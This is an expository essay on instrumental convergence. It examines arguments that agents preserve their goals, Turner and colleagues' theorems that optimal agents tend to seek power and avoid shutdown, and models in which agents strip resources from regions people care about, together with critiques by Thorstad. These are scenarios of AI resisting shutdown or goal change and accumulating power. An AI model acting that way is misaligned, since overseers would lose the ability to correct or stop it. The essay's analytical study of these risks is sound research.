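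The result also holds if she cares about whether her desires change. She then compares getting *a* with new desires to the better of two outcomes, getting *a* or *b* with her present desires. This is the fork with two outcomes on the right, so two-thirds of random agents keep their desires if all the values come from the same distribution. If she can't predict what her new self would choose, and thinks *a* and *b* equally likely, about 70 per cent keep their desires when the values are normally distributed. An agent who changes her desires gives up a choice that her present self would have made, so in these cases the bias towards keeping desires is a form of the bias towards further choices.

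It is not a bias towards survival either. As Gallow explained to a reader of the draft, an agent who dies hasn't kept her desires, but she hasn't changed them. He thinks an agent with this bias may be unlikely to let people shut her down to give her new desires. He is less sure whether she would try to get rid of those people, because they may help with some of her desires even while they threaten others.

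Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent who drops an end never breaks this rule. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. There was no cake to eat on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to act on the goal while she had it.

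The natural reply is that she went wrong on Monday. One critic argues this with a slightly simplified version of another of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. While she still wants the wall painted, she knows it won't be if she doesn't press the button. The critic concludes that pressing it is a necessary means to her end, just as buying paint is, and that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to.

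Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of the means she needs tomorrow, such as the paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. In their view, "setting oneself up to fail concerning a goal one currently has" is not irrational if the goal will be gone by the time of the failure, because the agent will no longer want what she fails to achieve.

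The critic has the stronger argument about agents who maximise expected utility. Marian scores her options by her values today, whatever she may want tomorrow, and today she prefers histories in which the wall is blue. Not pressing the button leads to a history she ranks lower, and the rule of maximising expected utility includes no exception for goals, so she should press it unless pressing has a drawback that outweighs the wall.

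Another participant in the discussion expressed the difference in symbols. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ the agent's values at the start, and Vₜ its values at time *t*. An agent might maximise either of two sums:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]  or  E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

An agent that maximises the sum with V₀ judges the whole future by its present values, so it will usually protect them. An agent that maximises the sum with Vₜ judges each moment by whatever it wants at that moment. It has no reason to protect its present goal, and would do best to replace it with one that is very easy to satisfy. The participant knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that is indifferent to whether its goal changes.

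Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but replied that the paper does not predict what agents will do. Its claim is only that an agent who gives up a goal has not been irrational. Southan also found it plausible that AI systems will have goals they protect, as people often do. But that would be a fact about those systems, and the thesis was supposed to hold for any rational agent, however alien.

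## Symmetries between futures: the power-seeking theorem

Random agents at a fork tend to take the branch with more outcomes when their values for the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the environment, without assuming independence. If one branch contains a copy of the other plus something extra, then for any list of values, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Their agents also keep moving from state to state, collecting value along the way, rather than stopping at a final outcome.

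### Two rooms and an off switch

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. It has finitely many states and acts. Each act leads to a next state, either with certainty or with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the act. A reward function, which represents the agent's final goal, gives each state a number that the agent collects at each step it spends there. A policy is a rule for which act to take in each state.

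Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an eight-state environment. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down. Each room has a doorway and two other spots. The paper marks these spots with arrows, and they could be a bench and a window.

| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Start | Left doorway, right doorway or shutdown |
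| Shutdown | Shutdown |
| Left doorway | Left bench or left window |
| Left bench | Left bench or left window |
| Left window | Left bench |
| Right doorway | Right bench or right window |
| Right bench | Right bench or right window |
| Right window | Right bench or right window |

Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning every action there leads straight back to it. The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can stay at the right window but has to leave the left window after one step.

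A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays on the left bench for ever makes the equivalent of 10 visits to it. If it goes back and forth instead, it makes about 5.3 visits to the bench and 4.7 to the window. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states *x*, of the discounted visits *f*(*x*) times the reward *R*(*x*):

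V = Σ f(x) × R(x)

This has the same form as expected utility, with discounted visits in place of probabilities.

The visit distributions available in a state are the agent's options there. At the start it has eleven: one that leads to shutdown, four in the left room and six in the right. Some options can be ignored because no goal makes them better than all the others. For example, going back and forth between the right bench and the right window can be ignored, since the agent does at least as well by settling at whichever it prefers. In the left room, going back and forth can be the best option, because it is the only way to keep returning to the window.

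### Copies, and what "most" means

Suppose each spot in the left room changes places with its counterpart on the right, while the start and shutdown stay where they are. All four ways of using the left room then become ways of using the right room. This is what it means for the right side to contain a copy of the left side. Two options on the right have no counterpart: the agent can settle at the window immediately, or after one step on the bench. (The definition allows only exchanges that undo themselves when repeated, so states can swap in pairs but three states can't move round in a circle.)

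Saying that "most" goals favour going right normally requires a probability distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing one by considering all the permutations of a reward function. Some permutations make going right optimal but not going left, and others do the reverse. Going right "tends to be optimal" if the first group is at least as large as the second for every reward function. So at least half the permutations of any reward function don't favour left over right.

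This definition allows ties. For example, a goal that values one state at 1 and all the others at 0 has eight permutations. Three favour the left room, three favour the right room and one favours shutdown. In the eighth, the valuable state is the start, which the agent can't return to, so its choice makes no difference. If two states are worth 1 and the other six are worth 0, there are 28 permutations. At γ = 0.9, ten favour the right room, eight favour the left room, seven favour shutdown, and three leave the two rooms tied. The right room has a small lead because an agent can stay at a valuable right window but can be at a valuable left one only every other step.

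The same definition covers an observer who is unsure of the agent's goal and has a probability distribution over reward functions. If permuting the states leaves that distribution unchanged, as Tarsney requires, the count becomes an ordinary probability. An agent with a randomly drawn goal is then at least as likely to find right optimal as left, which is weak convergence in Tarsney's sense. Right is strictly more likely to be optimal if the values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, because the right room has an extra option that is uniquely best for some goals.

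### One swap for every goal

The core of the proof is short. Take any goal that makes going left better than going right, and swap the rewards of the two rooms. The values of the two acts before and after the swap are then related as follows:

left after ≤ right before < left before ≤ right after

The first inequality holds because anything the agent can do in the left room after the swap has a counterpart in the right room before the swap. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that the original goal favours left. The last inequality holds because the right room contains a copy of the left room, and that copy now has the left room's old rewards, so the agent can do there whatever it would have done on the left. The new goal therefore favours right. Shutdown keeps its old reward, so if it was no better than going left before the swap, it is no better than going right afterwards.

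Every goal that favours left has a partner of this kind, and no two goals share a partner. So at least as many permutations favour right as favour left. The proof doesn't depend on what the values are or whether they are related.

Gallow's odds between two acts were even because mirroring a goal that favours either act gives a goal that favours the other. Swapping the rooms turns every goal that favours left into one that favours right, but some goals that favour right still do so after the swap. Suppose the left bench is worth 3, the right window is worth 5 and everything else is worth 0. At γ = 0.9 the agent goes right and settles at the window. After the swap, the right bench is worth 3 and the left window 5. The agent still goes right, because staying on the right bench is worth more to it than being at the left window every other step. Goals like this give the right room its majority.

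### A number for power

One view of power in philosophy is that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a quantity, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state *s*, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step, which stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

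Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent on the right bench can spend every later step at the bench or the window, whichever has the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3.

The left bench is in between. The agent can spend the next step at the better of the two spots, but if that is the window, it must return to the bench on the step after. Its average reward therefore alternates between 2/3 and 1/2, and discounting gives

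POWER(left bench) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

At γ = 0.9, this is (0.667 + 0.45)/1.9, or about 0.59.

| State | γ close to 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left bench | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Right bench | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead has as much POWER on the left bench as on the right, because having to leave the left window matters only from the second step.

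These numbers also depend on the distribution of goals. If the only goal under consideration is to be shut down, shutdown has the most POWER. The general result, Proposition 6.6, therefore uses permutations again. If the options in one state contain a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions. This comparison works for only two states at a time, because the distributions that give the left bench more POWER than shutdown may not be the same ones that give the right bench more POWER than the left.

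### From single acts to where agents end up

Proposition 6.9 applies this reasoning to acts. Suppose an agent at a fork can take act A or act B, and the options after A contain a copy of the options after B. If B never leads back to the fork, A tends to lead to at least as much POWER as B. If the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by taking A or B there, A also tends to be optimal. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. The convergent means can be harmless. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, since breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

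Exact copies are hard to find, because the two sides have to match step by step. Theorem 6.13, the paper's main result, avoids this problem because it is about an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. What happens on the way doesn't affect that average, which depends only on the pattern the agent eventually repeats, such as staying on a bench or going back and forth between two spots.

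The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, then for most goals the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The theorem also requires that patterns outside the two sets share no states with the patterns in them.

If the rewards in the eight-state example are again independent and uniform, about 47 per cent of agents that maximise average reward go right, 29 per cent go left and 24 per cent shut down. Those who go right split evenly between the bench and the window, so each of these spots attracts exactly as many agents as shutdown does. Most agents avoid shutdown because it is one place among several, not because they have a special dislike of being off.

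Corollary 6.14 generalizes this. If an agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay for ever, then for most goals it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. This applies to the right bench as much as to shutdown. But an agent can visit the bench and leave again, while shutdown is a terminal state, so the agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

The paper's larger example is Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and dies when a ghost catches it. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but discard the usual scoring, so a goal can be any assignment of values to states. In the position they consider, going left kills the player immediately and leads to a terminal "game over" state. Other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns reachable. Most goals therefore favour not going left, even though most of them do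 not resemble the game's original scoring.

The corollary guarantees only an "at least as many" tendency, but the tendency is much stronger in a case like this. Suppose there are 1,000 other states in which the player could stay for ever, and no two states have the same value. Each of these 1,001 states has the highest value in an equal share of the permutations, so at most about one permutation in a thousand favours going left. The 2021 paper leaves open how the strength of the tendency grows in general. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports a later lower bound on that strength, which rises with the amount of power at stake.

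The Pac-Man result concerns immediate death and doesn't imply that most agents would try to survive for long. Each "game over" state shows the final position, so dying elsewhere in the maze leads to a different terminal state, and some agents that avoid dying immediately will be heading for one of those.

### When moves can be undone

The theorem describes where agents tend to end up, so it predicts their next action only if that action limits where they can end up. An agent that can undo every move can reach the same long-run patterns from either branch of a fork, so if it cares only about those patterns, it has no reason to prefer one branch.

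The same holds for POWER. By Proposition 5.5, if two states can each reach the other in one step for certain, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A machine that could always switch itself back on one step after shutting down would have almost as much POWER when off as when on. Similarly, the corollary implies that most robots won't idle forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, but they may well pass through it.

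Turner and colleagues think that suitable forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible acts. That seems plausible when the act is switching off a machine that can't restart itself. But the general claim is a judgement about which environments matter, and no theorem in the paper supports it.

### When the futures overlap

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it, and an appendix to the paper gives a counterexample. An agent can go north, where it can then settle in any of three states, or north-east, where it can settle in only two of the same three. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north gives it a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, and going north-east gives it 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

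The reason is that north-east is the direct route to the two states that both branches share. Going north makes sense only for an agent whose favourite is the third state, and is a detour for the others. A very patient agent hardly minds the delay, but when both routes lead to the same place, even a tiny delay is enough to decide between them. POWER measures how well agents could do on average, while the probability that an act is optimal depends on how many goals it suits best. The two measures agree at a fork whose branches lead to separate futures, but they disagree here.

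Two options that are copies of each other can also differ in how often they are best if a third option overlaps with one of them. Suppose a traveller who cares about her long-run average reward can settle at the coast, settle at the lake, or keep going back and forth between the lake and the hills, where she can't stay. Staying at the coast and staying at the lake are copies of each other, but with independent uniform rewards, 42 per cent of travellers choose the coast and only 33 per cent choose the lake. The other 25 per cent go back and forth, and most of them would otherwise have chosen the lake. Theorem 6.13 excludes such cases by requiring that the remaining patterns share no states with the ones it compares.

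### When the agent is impatient

The results on shutdown also depend on the agent's patience. If γ is close to 0 and rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the agent picks whichever of the three states it can reach next has the highest reward. A third of random agents then go left, a third go right and a third shut down, whatever lies beyond the doorways.

Thorstad restates the result for the eight-state example as a ranking that holds at every discount rate, with the right room first, the left room second and shutdown last. But Turner and colleagues prove the part about shutdown only for average reward. Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover that part because neither room contains an exact copy of shutdown. An agent that shuts down is in the same state from the first step onwards, while one that enters a room always spends a step in a doorway.

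The ranking can fail. Suppose two of the eight states are worth −1 and the rest are worth 0, which can happen in 28 ways. For any γ between 0 and 1, in seven of these cases shutdown is optimal and going right is not, and in six the reverse holds. If the agent instead maximises average reward, seven cases favour going right and one favours shutdown. The results differ because a −1 at the doorway lowers the discounted total but not the long-run average.

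The paper only partly extends its results from agents that maximise average reward to agents that are merely very patient. It proves that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an act that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. It leaves a corresponding proof about which acts are optimal to future work.

### When the environment is irregular

A copy has to be exact, which is easiest to achieve in an environment with repeated parts. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns include three matching sets, one for each room. If the robot has to choose between an act that confines it to one room and an act that confines it to the other two, the theorem favours the second.

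Irregular chance events break the match, even when they barely change what agents choose. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places to stay. If rewards are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, two-thirds of agents enter the room. Now suppose that an agent in the room can't avoid spending 1 per cent of its time in the place it didn't choose. Every pattern in the room then mixes two states, so none matches shutdown, which is a single state, and the theorem no longer applies. Yet 66.3 per cent of agents still enter the room, down from 66.7 per cent.

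A large irregularity can also remove the tendency. If agents spend half their time in each place whatever they do, only 50 per cent enter the room, because the room's advantage came from a choice that is now left to chance. Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of futures as a subject for further work.

### When the agent can't find its best option

The theorems also assume that the agent knows how its environment works and always finds the best policy. The paper points out that some policy has the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win.

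The authors illustrate this with an environment in which the agent has 10^(10^10) acts. In one state, half of the acts lead to one ending and half to another. In a second state, two of the acts each lead to a different rare ending, and all the rest lead to a common one. The second state gives access to three endings, so for most distributions it has at least as much POWER as the first. But an agent that learns by trying acts at random will almost certainly never find the two rare endings, so in practice it can choose between endings only in the first state.

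POWER can also be defined using the best policy an agent knows about, rather than the best there is. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better state. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the theory to agents that don't choose optimally. Turner later added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because the post misrepresents the role of reward in training.

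### What is proved and what is conjectured

Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They state that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Real tasks are usually only partly observable, and agents that learn are rarely optimal, but Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over.

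They also conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. This follows from the corollary if deactivation is a terminal state and the agent could end up in other states instead. Many models of AI tasks represent shutdown this way, but that is the modeller's choice. Thorstad argues that one could reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave.

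The step from counting goals to predicting behaviour is also informal. The paper acknowledges that some permutations may be more likely goals than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argues that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner goes further in the dissertation, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. This prediction needs assumptions about the real world that the theorems don't supply.

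The best-known claim about resources is also a conjecture. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" extrapolates from its results to conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad notes that the paper offers no extended argument for this. The theorems don't mention resources or other agents, and one agent's POWER can rise without anyone else's falling. The paper concedes that there is not yet a formal account of whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

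The conjecture would follow from Theorem 6.13 only if the futures open to an agent that takes the resources contained a copy of the futures open to an agent that leaves them alone, including those in which other agents keep using the resources for their own projects.

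## Resources that many goals need

Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that agents tend to accumulate resources. Omohundro had argued earlier that they would do so because they need resources to pursue their goals. For example, a chess robot and a machine that calculates digits of pi both run on electricity, so both have a use for a power supply. A state or resource is a bottleneck if the routes to many different goals go through it, as with the travellers' cash machine.

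### What makes a resource a bottleneck

Travellers with different destinations all use the cash machine because cash can pay for a trip to any of them. If the machine issued tokens that only the coast line accepted, only travellers going to the coast would have a reason to collect them.

Cash serves many goals because people accept it in exchange for other things. On an uninhabited island, banknotes would be nearly useless. A resource can also serve many goals if it can be physically converted, as electricity can into heat, motion or computation. Without exchange or conversion, people with different goals need different equipment. A pianist needs a piano and a sailor needs a boat, so an observer who knew neither goal couldn't guess what either person would look for.

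For agents to seek a resource, it must also be scarce enough to limit their success. Every human project needs oxygen, but hardly anyone gathers it. Divers do, because the air in the tank limits how long they can stay underwater. Money is similar, in that a traveller who already has the fare doesn't stop at a cash machine.

Gathering resources is also worthwhile only if they help enough before the goal's deadline to justify the time and effort. If the coach leaves in two minutes and the queue for cash takes ten, a traveller without any does better to ask for a lift.

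### When it pays to gather first

Suppose an agent that tries for its goal now succeeds with probability *p*. It can instead gather resources first, which raises the probability to *p*′ but takes time, and the delay multiplies the value of success by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The agent should gather first when

d × p′ > p

With *d* = 0.9, an agent at 0.5 does better by gathering resources to reach 0.8, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.5. If the agent is already at 0.9, gathering more to reach 0.95 leaves it worse off, because 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

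Since *p*′ can't exceed 1, an agent whose present chance *p* is above *d* should never gather, however much the resources would help. Greater ability raises *p*, which leaves less to gain from gathering, but it may also speed up the gathering, which raises *d*.

The factor *d* can stand for impatience, spoilage, or the risk that the opportunity disappears during gathering. If that risk is 2 per cent a day and delay does no other harm, ten days of gathering give *d* = 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If gathering runs past a strict deadline, *d* is 0.

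In Gallow's example of an errand for a quart of milk, an agent with money and a shop nearby has a *p* close to 1, so it should set off at once, because gathering more resources would only delay it. If it has no money, *p* is 0, and it should first get some, provided the milk will still be worth something afterwards. It needs only the price of a quart, and gathering more than that would waste time.

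How many resources an agent gathers depends on how quickly the benefit of gathering more shrinks. In the table, the agent starts with a 50% chance of success, and each round of gathering halves its chance of failure.

| Rounds of gathering | Chance of success | Expected value, d = 0.9 per round | Expected value, d = 0.99 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.743 |
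| 2 | 0.875 | 0.709 | 0.858 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.683 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.636 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.581 | 0.936 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.527 | 0.934 |

The less patient agent should stop after two rounds and the more patient one after five. The economist Irving Fisher described the same pattern in business in *The theory of interest* (1930). In one example, a car maker scrapped much of his old machinery and gave up immediate income for the larger returns he expected from a new model. Waiting makes income grow, but the rate of return falls as people invest more.

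Some goals have no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If each round of gathering resources doubles the number of paperclips an agent can make, the agent should keep gathering at any discount factor *d* above one half until the returns fall. It would therefore gather forever only if the returns never ran out or it didn't mind waiting.

The rule can also be used to estimate roughly how many agents will gather the resource first. Suppose their present chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gathering halves each agent's chance of failure, so that *p*′ = (1 + *p*)/2. An agent should gather if *p* is below *d*/(2 − *d*). That covers 98 per cent of agents at *d* = 0.99, 82 per cent at *d* = 0.9 and 33 per cent at *d* = 0.5. The resource is equally useful in all three cases, but at *d* = 0.5 most agents pursue their goals directly.

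### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to show when an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each time step, the agent divides some of its pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, though it can always do nothing. Each action may change the region's state and returns some resources, possibly more than the agent put in. Unused resources stay in the pool.

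In this model, a resource is anything that makes further actions available, such as energy, a machine, a technique, or a way to reach a distant region.

The agent assigns a value to each state of each region, and it cares only about the state in which the universe ends up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives all of that region's states the same value. The agent follows the feasible strategy with the highest total value.

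The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a strategy within one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and later returns it. Their formal definition is narrower, because it requires the agent to get everything back at every step, and a solar panel leaves its owner short of energy for a while. The theorems therefore fit harvesting resources better than using them up first to gain more later.

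Under Theorem 1, if a "cheap lunch" in a region is compatible with some optimal strategy, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then some optimal strategy gathers resources there. This shows only that the agent has no reason to avoid gathering them.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every optimal strategy takes something from this region. Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from this one. The condition is that a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than *u*. A strategy that takes nothing gets at most *u* from the other regions, while one that takes the lunch and carries out the better plan gets more than *u*. This region adds the same fixed value to both totals, so a strategy that takes nothing can't be optimal.

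Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region. If the agent values the region's best state Δ more than its worst, it will still take something from the region whenever doing so gains it more than Δ elsewhere.

In all three theorems, a single act of gathering counts as taking something. None of them implies that the agent takes everything in the region.

### What the assumptions do

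Because only the final state counts, and the agent decides when to finish, delay costs nothing. In the gather-first rule this means that *d* is always 1, and any improvement in the agent's prospects justifies any amount of gathering. The agent with the milk errand has no place in the model. (David Thorstad's summary of the model adds up value over all the time steps, which would make some delays costly, but the original doesn't.)

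The agent also acts in every region at once. Taking resources from one region never keeps it from doing something else, whereas a person who goes to the cash machine can't be at the coach stop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to argue that richer supplies in space don't protect the Earth, since an agent can take both. They are answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and that living matter holds another 100 million. If the agent had a limited number of machines, it might reasonably send them to the asteroids first and reach its goal before it turned to the Earth.

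Extra resources never do harm in the model, because the agent can leave them in the pool without storing or guarding them. Regions affect one another only through the pool, so stripping one doesn't pollute its neighbour. Because the agent adds up its values for the regions, a gain in one can always make up for a loss in another.

Finally, the agent knows how everything works and finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a real system might not discover a profitable way to use a region, but they expect a powerful system to use the region if it discovered one.

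### Burning bits for energy

Their illustration is a Bit Universe, in which each region has *m* bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered and permanently useless. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it cares about the region each is in.

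Suppose the agent gives no weight to one region, *h*, and some weight to every other region. If the other regions have at least *m* zeros in total, the agent will burn all the bits in *h*, or all but one. As long as *h* has a usable bit and another region has a 0, the agent can burn that bit to improve the 0.

The condition about zeros is another form of the scarcity condition. If *h* has ten usable bits and the other regions have only four zeros, the agent can fix all four zeros by burning four bits. It then has no use for more energy, so it loses nothing by leaving the remaining six bits alone.

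An agent that gives *h* some weight doesn't leave it alone either. It will never finish with two zeros in *h*, because it could burn one of them and turn the other into a 1. But the agent doesn't always burn bits in the region it cares about least, because those bits may already be the way it wants them. Suppose three regions with weights 1, 2 and 3 each have one bit, set to 1, 0 and 0 respectively, and the agent needs energy to fix the bit in the region with weight 3. If it burns the 1 in the region with weight 1, its total is 3. If it burns the 0 in the region with weight 2, its total is 4, so it burns the 0.

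### Agents that are not indifferent

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results plausible but unsurprising, because an agent that doesn't care about people won't treat them well. But the convergence thesis was also supposed to cover agents that do care about people.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves said that anyone who already accepted Omohundro's argument would find the theorems trivial. Their model was a reply to people like Tipler, and it succeeds if one accepts its assumptions. Thorstad's complaint about variety is more serious, because an agent whose values are drawn at random will almost never be exactly indifferent to a region. A participant in the online discussion *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* also asked how sensitive the result is to changes in the model.

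One can get a partial answer by replacing indifference with random values. Suppose each region has two possible states, and the agent's values for all the states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The agent can leave *h* as it is, or it can strip *h*, which changes its state and yields enough energy to change one of *n* other regions. It leaves *h* alone only if it prefers *h* unstripped, and by a wider margin than the best improvement it could make elsewhere. There are *n* + 1 such margins, all equally likely to be the largest, and the largest is positive unless all of them are negative. So

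P(leave h alone) = (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (n + 1)

| Other regions where the agent could use the energy | Random agents that strip h |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the energy is useless elsewhere, an agent is as likely to take it as to leave it, as in Gallow's choice between two acts. The more uses the energy has, the more agents take it, including many that would have preferred to keep *h* as it was. So agents in this model don't have to be completely indifferent to *h* to gather resources from it, but the result does depend on *h* mattering no more to the average agent than any other region does.

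Thorstad objects to that assumption too. The weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and he thinks they could easily give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into the region instead of out of it, but it would use them to turn bits into 1s, whatever the inhabitants wanted. A large weight protects people only if the agent's values for their region match their own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a match is unlikely because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad answers that the theorems don't support this claim, and he is right, so they can't show how hard it would be to give an agent suitable values.

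Thorstad's question about how much agents would take applies here too, since moving some resources is usually harmless. The Bit Universe contains extreme transfers, but its agent has very simple values and no limit on what it will trade away. He finds it odd to imagine a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so.

Thorstad suggests several ways to make an agent less willing to sacrifice people. It could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by γ or γ². Suppose an act has a γ of 0.01 and is worth 1,000 times as much as a harmless alternative. An agent that multiplies by γ still prefers the act, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, but one that multiplies by γ² rejects it, since the result is 0.1. In another version, the agent ignores every act whose γ is below some threshold,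 however large the payoff. All of these rely on the agent's estimates being accurate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would agree that such changes could help, since they list two ways to avoid the problem: building agents that don't maximise, and giving the agent a goal that includes what people want for their region.

### Doorways

A bottleneck can also be a place. If a single door connects two rooms, every route between them goes through it. Researchers in reinforcement learning look for such bottlenecks because an agent that knows how to reach them learns faster.

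*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) describes a way for an agent to find bottlenecks from its own experience. The agent draws a map in which each state it has visited is a point and each move it has made is an arrow. The capacity of an arrow from *i* to *j* is the share of visits to *i* after which the agent moved to *j*. The algorithm picks a starting state and a target, then looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of arrows with the smallest total capacity whose removal would leave no route from the start to the target.

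Some minimum cuts only seal off a corner, so the algorithm also gives each cut a score:

quality = (states on one side × states on the other side) / arrows cut

If a single arrow through a doorway connects two rooms with 50 states each, cutting it scores 50 × 50 / 1 = 2,500. Cutting two arrows to isolate one corner state scores 1 × 99 / 2, or about 50. When a cut scores high enough, the agent treats the states just beyond it as bottlenecks and learns a separate routine for reaching each one.

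Menache and his co-authors tested the algorithm in mazes. In two-room mazes, it clearly improved learning within two or three attempts, while an earlier method based on counting visits needed about 25 in one of the same mazes. In a six-room maze, the agent had on average found three bottlenecks by the middle of its second attempt, before it had learned where the goal was.

Bottlenecks depend on how states connect, not on which states the agent wants to reach. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives this as the reason bottlenecks help with many tasks. Once an agent can reliably reach the door between two rooms, it is well placed to reach a goal anywhere in the next room.

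But each maze in the *Q-Cut* experiments had only one goal. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, considered every combination of start and destination on a map and worked out which routines would make the solutions easiest to find. On a map of connected rooms, the best routines led to the doorways. An agent given routines for reaching the corners learned more slowly than one with no routines. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time, the best division had three parts, one for each position of the largest disk.

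The survey describes a measure called betweenness, which counts how often a state lies on the shortest routes between other states. If every pair of states counts equally, it gives the probability that an agent with a random start and destination will pass through a given state. When a doorway is the only link between two 50-state rooms, the probability of passing through it is about 51 per cent, because nearly half of the journeys stay within one room. If ten rooms with ten states each open onto a hall, an agent in one room must use that room's door to reach 90 of the 99 other states in the rooms, or about 91 per cent.

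Some researchers weight each pair of states by the reward an agent can expect on the way between them, which makes the choice of bottlenecks depend on the goals again. According to the survey, most of these methods need an explicit map, so they are hard to use in large environments. The results also concern which states are worth learning to reach, and an agent that passes through a bottleneck such as a doorway has no reason to stay there or acquire more of them.

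### Owners who want different things

A market can lead people to choose the same means even when their goals have nothing physical in common. Fisher's separation theorem, named after Irving Fisher, who wrote *The Theory of Interest*, gives exact conditions for this. If people can borrow and lend freely at a single interest rate, and know what each investment will pay, all owners will choose the same investments, however much their tastes differ.

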